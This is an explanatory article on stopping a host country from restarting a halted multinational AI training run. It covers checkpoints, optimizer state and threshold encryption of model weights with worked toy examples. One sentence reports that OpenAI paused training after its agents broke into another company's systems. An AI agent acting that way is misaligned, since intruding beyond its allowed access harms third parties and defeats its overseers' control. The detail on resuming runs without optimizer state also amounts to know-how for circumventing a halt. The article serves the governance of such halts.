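# Preventing one country from restarting a halted multinational AI training run

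## What is a halted multinational training run, and who could restart it?

A multinational AI training run would be a project in which several governments jointly pay for and oversee the training of one large AI model. No such project exists, but researchers have published designs for one since at least 2023, partly because a shared project could slow down or stop at a dangerous moment, which competing companies and states find hard to do. After the members halt the run, the country that hosts the data centre could still restart it, because its government controls the police and the power grid around the site. If the host does so without the consent that the members' agreement requires, this is a unilateral restart. Four measures might prevent one: encrypting the saved model so that no country can open it alone, keeping it under joint control (escrow), destroying it while the other members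 verify the destruction, and controlling the chips.

### What a stopped run leaves behind

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random values, feeds the model a batch of text or other data, and measures the error in its predictions. The developer then computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error. These results together make up the gradient, which an algorithm called the optimizer uses to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. The cycle then repeats with the next batch. A training run consists of a very large number of these cycles on thousands of connected chips. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that developers use to train most large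 models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Each batch is a small sample, so its gradient is noisy, and most optimizers keep running averages of past gradients to compensate. Adam, the best known, keeps two averages for every weight, one of the gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). At each step it changes the weight by −η·m/(√v + ε), where η is a step size that the developer chooses and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero (a small correction applies in the first steps). These averages are called the optimizer state, and with Adam they contain twice as many numbers as the weights.

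Chips fail often in a cluster of this size, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, which contains the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the training data. An engineer who loads the checkpoint onto working chips can resume the run from that point, losing only the work done since.

A halted training run is easier to restart than a demolished uranium enrichment plant is to rebuild. Rebuilding the plant means constructing halls and installing centrifuges, which takes years and is visible to satellites. A halted run remains stored as a file. For a model with one trillion weights, storing three four-byte numbers per weight takes 12 terabytes, which fits on a few drives that one person can carry. Restarting the run also requires chips, the training program, the data and people who know how to operate them, but the data centre where the run stopped already has all of these.

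AI companies halted and resumed training more than once in 2026, always on their own authority. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that on 28 August it restarted a large run it had held back for longer. A second pause, in September, lasted 11 days, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. No outside party controlled the restarts or could veto them. The reviewers OpenAI named in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board. Anthropic more recently delayed the start of a run rather than halting one. It put off pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training,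 urges AI guardrails*, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its own progress on security, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

### The closest proposal: Intelsat for AGI

Early designs for a joint project covered stopping in more detail than what happens afterwards. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI development and with methods to abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities. If the consortium could not show that its models were safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence before starting again. They wanted the facility in a "geopolitically and geographically neutral" place. Neutrality makes a seizure less likely, but the host country might still be able to seize the facility.

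The philosopher William MacAskill came closer to the problem of a restart in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026 by the research organisation Forethought. He called his plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop the AGI and would ban frontier training runs outside the project. Half of the computing power would be in the United States.

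The plan includes two safeguards relevant to a restart. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could use. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill proposes both safeguards to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI". He proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and much of the case for joint custody of the weights depends on whether it is.

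MacAskill's scenario is a country that seizes a finished model. A host that resumes an unfinished run raises a slightly different problem, because the members must also decide who may end a halt. He thinks that being able to stop for even a few months at a time would be very valuable, and he would accept faster AI development in exchange for more control over stopping and starting. Yet halting or resuming a run is not on his list of major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. That list includes when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and how to enforce the project's agreements. Everything else needs a simple majority, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. It could therefore win a vote to resume without any other member's support, unless the members treated a halt as a matter of enforcement or wrote it into the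 safety policy, which the draft treaty requires a supermajority to adopt.

The encryption would then matter more than the vote, because each founder would count equally in decrypting the weights, regardless of its share of the votes. With 52% of the votes, the United States would still need five other founders to open the weights. Six other founders could open them against American wishes, even though the other members could never reach two thirds of the votes without the United States. MacAskill does not discuss this mismatch. His draft treaty puts half the computing power on American territory but includes neither the kill switches nor the encryption.

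MacAskill calls the note work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same text, he adds that the United States plausibly would not accept the kill switches. He offers a milder variant, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the GPUs and can destroy its own if it believes that others are breaking the agreement. Smaller members could then deny their chips to a defector, but they could not disable the defector's own chips. MacAskill also says that he has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all.

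### A project with nine custodians

Using his numbers, suppose that nine countries, the custodians, each hold one share of a decryption key, and that any six of them together can open a checkpoint. This is called threshold encryption, and six is the quorum. One member, the host, has half of the project's chips on its soil. The project begins a run that should take 100 days on all its chips, and on day 80 the members agree to halt.

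Twenty days of work remain. If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, the host can finish alone in 40 days on its half, as long as it has a readable checkpoint. Without one, it would have to start over, which would take 200 days. Keeping the host from using the checkpoint therefore gives the other members 160 days of lead time. These figures depend on how the machines are arranged. If the project had trained the model only on the host's half, the host would need only 20 days to finish, because it would lose no chips by acting alone.

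### Who could restart alone

The host government has the most direct route to restarting the run. It can send troops or officials to the site, expel foreign staff, keep the power on and declare the agreement suspended on grounds of national security. It can do this without understanding the model, but it needs people who can operate the cluster, and in MacAskill's plan those people work for the company the project has hired.

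That company could also restart the run by itself. Its engineers wrote the training program, hold the administrator accounts and know which checkpoint is good, so if the halt is only an instruction to them, it lasts only as long as they obey it. A commercial developer also has its own reasons to finish an expensive model. But it would struggle to hide a job on tens of thousands of chips from the host government, so it would more likely act with that government's approval or under its orders. Other members could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the restart or only requested it, and they may not need to for the purposes of a halt agreement.

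An insider poses a more serious threat by stealing from the project than by restarting the run. A single employee cannot commandeer half the project's chips for 40 days, but might copy 12 terabytes and pass them to a government that can supply the chips, including the host's. A RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) found that, without government help, companies may be unable to prevent motivated states from stealing weights. In a multinational project, the government best placed to help at a given site is the host's, which is the one the other members want to guard against.

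### Four kinds of stop

"Halt" can mean four things, and the amount of work the host would need to do to restart the run differs greatly among them. In the table's example, the host acts alone on its half of the chips.

| Kind of stop | What the host still has | Days to a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Power off | Chips and a readable checkpoint | 40 |
| Chips blocked | A readable checkpoint | 40, once it has unblocked its chips or found as many elsewhere |
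| Checkpoint locked | Chips and an unreadable checkpoint | 200; 40 with a secret copy or five other custodians' shares |
| Checkpoint destroyed | Chips | 200; 40 with a secret copy |

Switching off the power is the simplest way to stop a run and the easiest to reverse. The chips lose what is in their working memory, but the drives keep the checkpoint. The host controls the building and can turn the power back on and resume the run whenever it wants, though inspectors on site would at least notice the restart.

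Blocking the chips means that the machines have power but cannot do the training, because someone has triggered a kill switch or cut the connections between them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, rated data-centre controls "high" in technological readiness, meaning that there are no technological hurdles. They rated controls built into the chips "low", meaning that not even working prototypes exist. These ratings cover only whether a tool can be built. The host could still occupy a data centre with a working switch, or carry a checkpoint to another set of chips.

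Locking the checkpoint leaves the chips free and makes the file unreadable until the quorum agrees. It also prevents uses of the model that a ban on training would not cover. Barnett and colleagues separate restrictions on training from restrictions on inference (running a model) and post-training (adjusting a model further after its main run). On day 80 the project already has a capable, unfinished model, and a host with readable weights could run it, or refine it with modest resources, without resuming the main run. Nobody can do either with weights they cannot decrypt. MacAskill's plan mentions only the weights, so a lock designed for a halted run would also have to cover the optimizer state. Barnett and colleagues rate the security of model weights "medium", which they define as taking significant effort to put into practice.

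Destroying the checkpoint removes the need to trust custodians, since there is no longer a key for anyone to misuse. But it is the only one of the four stops that makes the members lose their own work. In the example, the project would lose 80 days of training on all its chips and would have to repeat it if the members later decided that the danger had passed. Barnett and colleagues say that the design of a halt must take account of its reversibility "once safety is assured", and destroying the checkpoint makes a halt hard to reverse. It also doesn't remove any copy that the host made earlier. If the host kept one on day 79, it could still resume the run and the other eight members could not.

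## What does a host need to resume a halted run?

To resume a halted run, a host needs the checkpoint, which contains the weights and the optimizer state. It also needs the training program and its settings, the data, the chips and the staff, all of which are already on its soil. Locking or destroying the checkpoint takes away both the weights and the optimizer state, but the host could manage without the optimizer state.

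### What the host keeps

The training program is small, and each site that trains the model needs its own copy. Each site also needs the data close by, because the chips read it throughout the run. The run's position in the data can be stored as a single number. Marin, a project that trains open-source language models, orders its data with a formula that gives the place of any item without a stored list, so the step at which the run stopped is enough to find the next batch.

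Denying the host the original data would probably not stop it, because a model can continue its training on different text. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), researchers trained a model with 10 billion weights on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large English text collection. They then trained it on 300 billion tokens from another collection, SlimPajama, mixing in 5% of the old text to keep the model from forgetting it. Its average loss over both collections, a measure of prediction errors, ended at 1.89, compared with 1.87 for a model trained on both from the beginning. A smaller model that moved from English to German also matched its counterpart, although a quarter of its later text had to come from the old collection. A host could find substitutes for public text like this more easily than for data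 that a company wrote or bought for itself.

The settings include the learning-rate schedule, which changes the step size η as the run proceeds. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (Mitra, 2026) studies training on machines that lose power at predictable times, such as satellites passing through the Earth's shadow. Mitra argues that a pause does no harm to training if the engineer restores the weights and the full optimizer state and lets the schedule count only the time spent training. Each update depends on the weights, the averages, the step size and the next batch, and a pause changes none of them. Mitra trained a small language model with pauses, and it ended with exactly the same score as one trained without them. The host can therefore resume the run three years later and lose nothing by waiting, as long as it still has machines that can run the program.

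Staff might be harder to replace. When Marin's engineers trained a model with 32 billion weights, its loss kept spiking, and by step 80,000 they could no longer suppress the spikes, even though they had capped the size of updates and skipped suspicious ones. Rebuilding the optimizer state and trying a different optimizer did not stop the spikes, which ended only after the engineers changed the model's architecture. A host that seized the site without its engineers might load the checkpoint and then fail at a problem like this one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that few researchers can meaningfully advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them secretly. But a host government would not have to recruit anyone if it won over the company hired by the project.

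### What the checkpoint contains

Adam updates its two running averages, m and v, at every step. If g_t is a weight's gradient at step t, then:

m_t = β₁·m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)·g_t

v_t = β₂·v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)·g_t²

The constants β₁ and β₂, normally 0.9 and 0.999, determine how slowly old values lose weight in each average. Both averages start at zero and would otherwise be too close to zero early on, so Adam divides m_t by 1 − β₁^t and v_t by 1 − β₂^t before it computes the step from m/√v. This correction fades as t grows. The direction in which the weight moves depends mostly on m, while v adjusts the size of the step for the usual size of that weight's gradients.

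At four bytes per number, the weights of a trillion-weight model take up 4 of the checkpoint's 12 terabytes, and the optimizer's two averages take up the other 8. Four bytes is realistic, since Marin kept both the weights and the optimizer state of an earlier model at that precision. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, cite methods that store each number in the averages in one byte or even half a byte, which would reduce the 8 terabytes to 2 or 1.

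Many developers compute with a copy of the weights at two bytes per weight and keep a more precise master copy, at four bytes per weight, for the updates. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a checkpoint then takes up at least seven times as much space as the two-byte model, which comes to 14 terabytes in the example. The master copy is in the same file as the optimizer's averages, so if the members encrypt only the file labelled as the model, they leave a complete and more precise set of weights unencrypted in the optimizer file.

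### Restarting with the weights alone

The host might have the weights but not the averages. This could happen if it copied only the weights to save space, since they make up a third of the 12 terabytes. It could also happen by agreement, if the members wanted to keep using the unfinished model during the halt and hoped that erasing the optimizer state would be enough to prevent further training.

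The averages are easy to rebuild, because they contain only recent information. An average with decay β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, which is 10 steps for m and 1,000 for v at the standard settings. If the engineer had preserved v, gradients from before the halt would make up 37% of it after 1,000 further steps (0.999^1000) and 5% after 3,000. By then it makes little difference whether v started from its old value or from zero. Some developers use shorter windows, such as 20 steps for v with β₂ = 0.95.

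Until Adam's moving averages, m and v, have refilled, its updates are the wrong size. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) describes this problem for weights that a training program removes and later adds back. These weights start with m = 0 and v = 0 late in a run, when the step counter is too high for the early-step correction to have any effect. After one gradient g, m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g², so Adam moves the weight by 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times the learning rate η. In ordinary training, successive gradients partly cancel in m, and a weight whose gradient is pure noise typically moves by about 0.23η, so the first step is about 14 times too large. If the engineer also resets the step counter, the correction works again and the first step equals η, which is still about four times the usual size.

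When every weight in a model takes oversized steps at once, the loss jumps. The usual remedy is to lower the learning rate and raise it again over several hundred steps. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studies this "re-warming" in models that continue training on new data, and finds that a longer re-warming smooths the change in the loss but hardly affects the final loss. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) reaches the same result from an equation fitted to training runs.

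Most experiments suggest that the lasting damage is small:

- The researchers behind *Simple and Scalable Strategies* continued training a model with 405 million weights, once with its optimizer state and once without. The losses were similar after 40 billion more tokens.
- Mitra discarded the state at every pause while training a small language model. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, ended at 25.61, against 24.86 with the state preserved. With longer pauses, the penalty was 0.32. A host would lose the state only once, so its penalty should be smaller.
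- In *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), researchers gave a model with 31 million weights an outdated optimizer state for half of its layers, to imitate a checkpoint with missing parts. After 2,500 more steps, its perplexity was 0.056 worse than the 23.90 of the undamaged run.
- In *MISA* (2025), researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights a few layers at a time and cleared the optimizer state whenever they switched layers. Preserving the state instead made no significant difference in fine-tuning and produced worse results in pretraining. They had no good explanation for this.

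Some developers clear the averages on purpose. Topollai and Choromanska found that regular resets improve training when the averages are stored at low precision, because rounding can otherwise freeze them at old values. Resets often helped much less at full precision.

Few public records show how large the spike in loss is, or how long it lasts, when a run restarts without its optimizer state. *The Optimizer State Bug* (Robin, 2026) gives figures for a model with about a billion weights at Kroonen AI, a small company whose program failed to load the optimizer state after a maintenance stop. The loss was about 1.1 to 1.3 before the stop, 2.68 on the first step after the restart, and 1.92 after 50 steps. An earlier attempt to restart the same run had loaded scrambled weights, so part of the increase may come from faulty loading of the weights.

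Engineers who build tools for saving checkpoints take a stricter view. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) says that the optimizer state "cannot be omitted" when restarting a run, and *LLMTailor* warns of large spikes and noisy updates when it is missing. This is good advice for a developer who has the state and wants to avoid any loss of quality, but a host that restarts a run against the wishes of eight other countries would probably accept a slightly worse model.

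All of these direct tests used models far smaller than one trillion weights. Large models are more prone to training problems, although the optimizer's averaging window does not depend on model size. Marin's 32-billion-weight run is the closest to a large-scale test, and its evidence is mixed. When the engineers switched to a different optimizer, which had to build its averages from scratch, the run continued for a few thousand steps before the loss diverged. But the run was already unstable before the switch, and they traced the instability to the architecture. After they changed the architecture, the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps. Marin recorded elsewhere that this restart preserved the optimizer state, so it shows how quickly a large model can recover from a disruption but does not test a restart from weights alone.

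In the example, suppose the full run takes 200,000 steps, close to the 192,000 used for Marin's 32B model. The project completes 2,000 steps a day, and the host alone completes 1,000. Rebuilding v would take the host one to three days. Even if the training done in that period were useless, the host would finish in 41 to 43 days instead of 40. Erasing only the optimizer state is therefore a poor compromise, because it delays the host by a few days at most.

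### Older checkpoints and replay

Developers keep many checkpoints, partly because they often need to go back to one. When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, its engineers saw roughly 20 loss spikes. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that they recovered by loading a checkpoint from about 100 steps before each spike and skipping the batch that triggered it. Marin kept a permanent full checkpoint every 20,000 steps when training its earlier model. At that rate, the example project would have one for every ten days of training.

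The host can resume from any saved checkpoint. If the members lock the checkpoint from day 80 but overlook the one from day 70, the host has 30 project days of work left, which takes 60 days on half the chips. In general, a checkpoint from day d leaves the host 2 × (100 − d) days from the finished model. Even one from day 40 would save the host 80 days compared with starting over, so a lock has its full effect only if it also covers every older checkpoint.

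If the project kept detailed logs, the host could also repeat the missing steps exactly. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes such a method, designed to remove all effects of chosen training examples from a model. During the original run, the program records the order of the examples and each small batch's random seed, learning rate and training step. To replay the run, an engineer loads an earlier checkpoint and feeds the same batches through the same software on the same type of chip. With a model of 2.8 billion weights, the replay reproduced every weight and the entire optimizer state bit for bit. The logs took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for a checkpoint.

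Replay does not save any computation. X's original run took 3,183 seconds and its replay took 3,192. The method also needs an earlier checkpoint and logs recorded from the start, because the logs cannot be reconstructed afterwards. X tested replay only on single GPUs, in short continuations of models that other developers had already trained. With many GPUs, results can also vary with the order in which the chips combine them. X has not demonstrated exact replay on many GPUs or for the full pretraining of a frontier model.

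The host gains little from reproducing the run exactly, because a slightly different model would serve it just as well. Exact reproduction matters more to the project. If the members destroyed all checkpoints and later decided to continue, they could replay the run to recover exactly the model whose behaviour they had already tested, though they would have to repeat the 80 days of training.

The table shows how long the host would need in each case, working alone on half of the project's chips right after the halt.

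| What the host has | Work left, in days on all chips | Days to a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint from day 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Weights from day 80, no optimizer state | 20.5 to 21.5 | 41 to 43 |
| Full checkpoint from day 70, with or without logs | 30 | 60 |
| Full checkpoint from day 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Optimizer averages or logs, but no weights | 100 | 200 |
| Neither weights nor optimizer state | 100 | 200 |

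### How better algorithms erode a halt

The 200-day figure in the last row applies only at the moment of the halt. Researchers keep finding better architectures, optimizers and ways to select data, so developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability. Barnett reports published estimates of this decline ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, a host that starts from scratch t years after the halt needs 200/r^t days. At the slowest published rate, r = 3, this is about 67 days after one year and 22 days after two. At r = 60, it is just over three days after one year. The delay is very uncertain because these estimates of r differ by a factor of 20, and the highest rate may not last. But even the lowest rate cuts the delay by two thirds in a year. These figures assume the host gets no more chips, and doubling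 its chips would halve each figure.

Destroying the checkpoint therefore delays the host less as training methods improve. On day 80, it puts the host 160 days further from a finished model. A year later, at the threefold rate, the difference is only 27 days. After about 18 months, a new run with better methods would take 40 days, the same as finishing the old one. At the sixtyfold rate, this would happen in less than five months. The old checkpoint would keep its advantage somewhat longer than these figures suggest, because some of the new methods would also help to finish the old run. Marin, for example, changed a model's architecture and data partway through training.

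The published rates also come from a period when companies competed at full speed and could test ideas in large experiments. A halt that stopped such experiments might slow progress, but a ban on large training runs alone would not end it. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

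*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with such restrictions. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research that advances general AI capabilities. The parties would check compliance with the research restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. Barnett co-wrote the draft and works at the same institute as Scher and Abecassis, so the two works are not independent support for the idea.

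Enforcing these rules would be harder than guarding a file. Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and that governments might deny inspectors access to classified programmes. He adds that restrictions on human researchers would work far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves. If the members keep using their unfinished model for AI research during the halt, they may shorten the time the host would need to start over.

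## Can a checkpoint be encrypted so that no single country can open it?

The members can encrypt a stored checkpoint so that no country can open it alone. Cryptographers worked out most of the methods decades ago, although the American standards agency, NIST, has yet to standardise the parts that several countries would operate together. The program that saves the checkpoint encrypts it with a new random key. It then encrypts that key so that recovering it requires at least six of the nine custodians to act together.

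### Locking a large file with a small key

The fresh key, or data key, is a random 32-byte number. The program uses it to encrypt the weights, the optimizer state and everything else in the 12-terabyte file with AES-256, a widely used cipher. Reading the file requires the data key, and guessing it would mean searching 2^256 possibilities. The program then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key, stores the wrapped key beside the file and erases the unwrapped copy.

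Envelope encryption encrypts data with one key, then encrypts that key with a second. Google uses it by default for the data that its cloud customers store. Google Cloud's guide *Envelope encryption* recommends a new data key for every write and the GCM mode of AES, which also detects any later change to the file. The second key never leaves Google's key store, so whoever controls access to the store decides who can read the data.

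In a multinational project, a single key store would give one party access to every checkpoint. The project would instead use a key pair, so that anyone could encrypt with the public key but decrypting would require the private key. The custodians would publish a joint public key, and each would hold one share of the private key. The training program needs only the public key, so it can encrypt a new checkpoint every hour without contacting anyone. If it does so from the first day, the older checkpoints that the host could otherwise fall back on will also be encrypted.

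### Splitting a key into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. Doing this with padlocks takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Nine custodians with a quorum of six would need 126 locks and 56 keys each. Shamir's method replaces the locks and keys with a single number for each person.

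His method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on. This example uses a toy key between 0 and 10, as a NIST bulletin (2019) does. The key is 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. A dealer picks the slope 3 at random, draws the line y = 7 + 3x, and gives each custodian the height of the line at their own number. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Custodian 1 gets 10, custodian 2 gets 2 (from 13) and custodian 3 gets 5 (from 16).

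Custodians 1 and 3 can find the key by redrawing the line. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the height changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. A change of 6 over two steps gives a slope of 3, so the key, which is the height at x = 0, is 10 − 3 = 7.

Custodian 1 knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. For each possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits that point. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven keys remain equally likely, however much computing power custodian 1 has. For a real key, the dealer uses a prime larger than the key, and for a quorum of six, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients. Five custodians who pool their shares then learn nothing about the key.

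Each share is as large as the secret. If the project split the checkpoint directly, every custodian would have to store 12 terabytes, and six of them would have to bring 72 terabytes together to open it. Encrypting the checkpoint and splitting the 32-byte key takes only 32 bytes per custodian and protects the checkpoint almost as well, because the encrypted file is useless without the key. For the same reason, every founder could keep a full copy of the encrypted file. MacAskill's proposal for Forethought, to give each founder a part of the encrypted weights, could work this way. The guarantee is slightly weaker than if the checkpoint were split directly. Fewer than six of Shamir's shares reveal nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, whereas the encrypted file is safe only as long as nobody breaks the encryption.

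### Decrypting without assembling the private key

Shamir suggested that a company could sign its cheques with a device that reads three executives' cards, assembles a temporary copy of the signing key and destroys it afterwards. The custodians could recover their private key the same way, but the device would briefly hold a key that opens every checkpoint the project has saved. If the host controlled the device and copied the key, it could open checkpoints without the custodians from then on.

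Threshold decryption avoids this. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, describe it as a joint computation that gives the result of decryption "without combining the private/secret key in any single place". One well-known version uses powers of a public number g:

1. The private key is s, and the public key is h = g^s. Custodian i holds the share s_i.
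2. To wrap a data key, the training program picks a random number r and masks the data key with h^r. It stores g^r beside the masked key and erases r.
3. To open it, each custodian raises g^r to the power of its own share and sends the result, its decryption share.
4. Anyone can combine enough decryption shares into (g^r)^s, which equals h^r, and remove the mask.

For the toy key, suppose g = 2 and every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-11 arithmetic as the shares. The public key is 2^7 = 128, which reduces to 13. If the program picks r = 3, it stores 2^3 = 8 and uses 13^3, which reduces to 12, as the mask. Custodian 1, whose share is 10, sends 8^10, which reduces to 3. Custodian 3, whose share is 5, sends 8^5, which reduces to 16.

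The custodians' shares would give the key through the formula 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves 7 modulo 11. The multipliers 7 and 5 depend only on which custodians take part. Using them as exponents gives 3^7 × 16^5, which leaves 12, the mask. Custodians 1 and 3 have recovered the mask without either of them sending a share or anyone computing the private key.

With numbers this small, an onlooker could find custodian 1's share by trying all eleven exponents, but nobody knows a practical way to find it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are of realistic size. The six custodians therefore release only the data key for one checkpoint, and the host has to ask again for the next.

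In this simple version, the host can trick the custodians by disguising its request. It multiplies the stored value g^r by a known power of g, presents the result as the key to some harmless file, and removes the change from the answer. The scheme in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack* blocks this by attaching a proof that whoever wrapped the key knew r, and custodians refuse to process any wrapped key without a valid proof. In the paper's analysis, an attacker who controls one custodian fewer than the quorum and can send the honest ones wrapped keys of its choice learns effectively nothing about a message, as long as no honest custodian processes that message's own ciphertext. In the example, a host that controlled five shares would need only one honest custodian to process the checkpoint's wrapped key by mistake, so the custodians must check which file they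 are opening.

That analysis assumes the attacker decides in advance which custodians to corrupt. *Back to the future* (Shoup, 2025) modifies the scheme slightly so that it also resists an attacker who chooses targets along the way. Such an attacker is a more realistic model of a government that pressures whichever custodian seems most likely to give in.

### Creating the key without a dealer

The dealer in Shamir's method knows the whole key, so none of the nine countries would want another to be the dealer. With distributed key generation, the custodians create the shares together, without a dealer. Each custodian picks its own random line and sends every custodian, including itself, the height of that line at the recipient's number. Each recipient then adds up the heights it receives. In the toy example, this could look as follows, with all values modulo 11.

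| Line chosen by | To custodian 1 | To custodian 2 | To custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1: 2 + 6x | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Custodian 2: 9 + 4x | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Custodian 3: 7 + 4x | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Sum (the share) | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The three lines add up to 7 + 3x, so the custodians end up with the same shares as before. The private key is the sum of their starting numbers, 2 + 9 + 7 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. No custodian knows the other two starting numbers, so none can compute the key alone. Each publishes 2 to the power of its own starting number, modulo 23, which gives 4, 6 and 13. Multiplying these modulo 23 gives 13, the same public key as before.

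A hostile member could sabotage this by sending wrong values, and the others might not notice until a restart failed. To prevent this, each custodian also publishes 2 to the power of its slope. Custodian 1 publishes 4 for its starting number and 18 for its slope. Custodian 3, who received a 9 from custodian 1, computes 2^9, which leaves a remainder of 6, and compares it with 4 × 18^3, which also leaves 6. If the remainders differed, custodian 3 could complain, and the group could expel the cheating member before the run began. The published values also let the others check each decryption share later, so they could identify a custodian that promised to help and then sent an invalid share.

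### Replacing stolen shares

A halt may last for years, which gives a spy time to steal shares one by one. Shamir noted in 1979 that the shares can change while the secret stays the same. The custodians each pick a random line that starts at 0, send out its heights as before, and add the new values to their shares. If the new lines add up to 2x, the toy shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 1, 6 and 0. The key is still 7, so the public key does not change and nobody has to re-encrypt the checkpoint.

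A spy who stole custodian 1's old share (10) and custodian 3's new one (0) would draw a line through them and get the wrong key, 4. With a yearly refresh in the real project, the spy would have to steal six shares within the same year. But the refresh protects the key only if the custodians destroy their old shares, because six old shares from the same period still open the file. A custodian cannot prove to the others that it has destroyed its old share. Brandão and Peralta ask designers to discuss how their schemes would recover from this kind of slow theft, but do not require them to include a refresh.

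### How far the standards have come

AES is a long-standing American federal standard. ML-KEM, which wraps keys in a way that should resist quantum computers, became one in 2024. The joint operations have no such standard yet, though NIST lists five publications on threshold cryptography since 2019, including a roadmap, draft notes on signatures and the 2026 call.

Under NIST's call, teams first present a public preview and then submit a specification, open-source code and performance measurements. NIST gathered 60 previews in three rounds. About two thirds cover digital signatures, and only seven cover public-key encryption, the category the project would need. Others offer distributed key generation and verifiable sharing. The call set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for complete submissions, but NIST has since said it will confirm the deadlines only after the third round. It expects to publish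 a first report on the submissions in about 2027, and any standard would come later.

The custodians could use a scheme before it becomes a standard, but nine governments would have to agree on one they all trust. Public review would help, particularly if the United States is the host, since the others might hesitate to rely on an American agency's assurance. Brandão and Peralta also want threshold decryption to give the same result as ordinary decryption. If it does, the project could wrap its data keys with existing software, and only the custodians would need new programs.

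Quantum computers are another reason to wait for better schemes. In the version with powers of g, a large quantum computer could recover the private key from the public key, and the host could keep the encrypted file until it had such a machine. NIST plans to stop allowing this kind of public-key encryption by 2035. By then, the file would probably be of little use for finishing the run because training methods would have improved, though the host might still want to run the unfinished model.

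Schemes that resist quantum computers are newer and bulkier. *IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB* (Boudgoust, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose wrapped key takes up less than 30 kilobytes, down from 540 in an earlier design by two of the same researchers. The team has also submitted a preview to NIST of *Amber* (Boudgoust, del Pino and colleagues, 2026), in which any agreed number of custodians can open a wrapped key. The size hardly matters next to a 12-terabyte checkpoint, and the scheme can be slow because it would rarely be used. The project's main concern would be whether enough cryptographers have tried to break the scheme. The project could wrap the data key in two layers, one quantum-resistant and one of the older kind, so that an attacker would have to break both. The values that the custodians publish to check their shares would also need to resist quantum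 computers. Brandão and Peralta warn that check values of the older kind can expose an otherwise resistant key to a quantum computer.

### A halt and an authorised restart

In the example project, the custodians create the joint key before training starts, and the program locks each checkpoint when saving it. The run completes 2,000 steps a day, so it has reached step 160,000 when the members halt it on day 80. The table shows what each party does and what a shared log would record. A fingerprint is a short number that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

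| Stage | Who acts | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | All nine custodians create the key | The public key and the check values |
| Each checkpoint | The training program encrypts and wraps | Step number, fingerprints of the encrypted file and the wrapped key |
| Halt | Members vote; operators save a last checkpoint and erase the data key | The vote, step 160,000 and the final fingerprints |
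| During the halt | Custodians refresh their shares | Date, participants and new check values |
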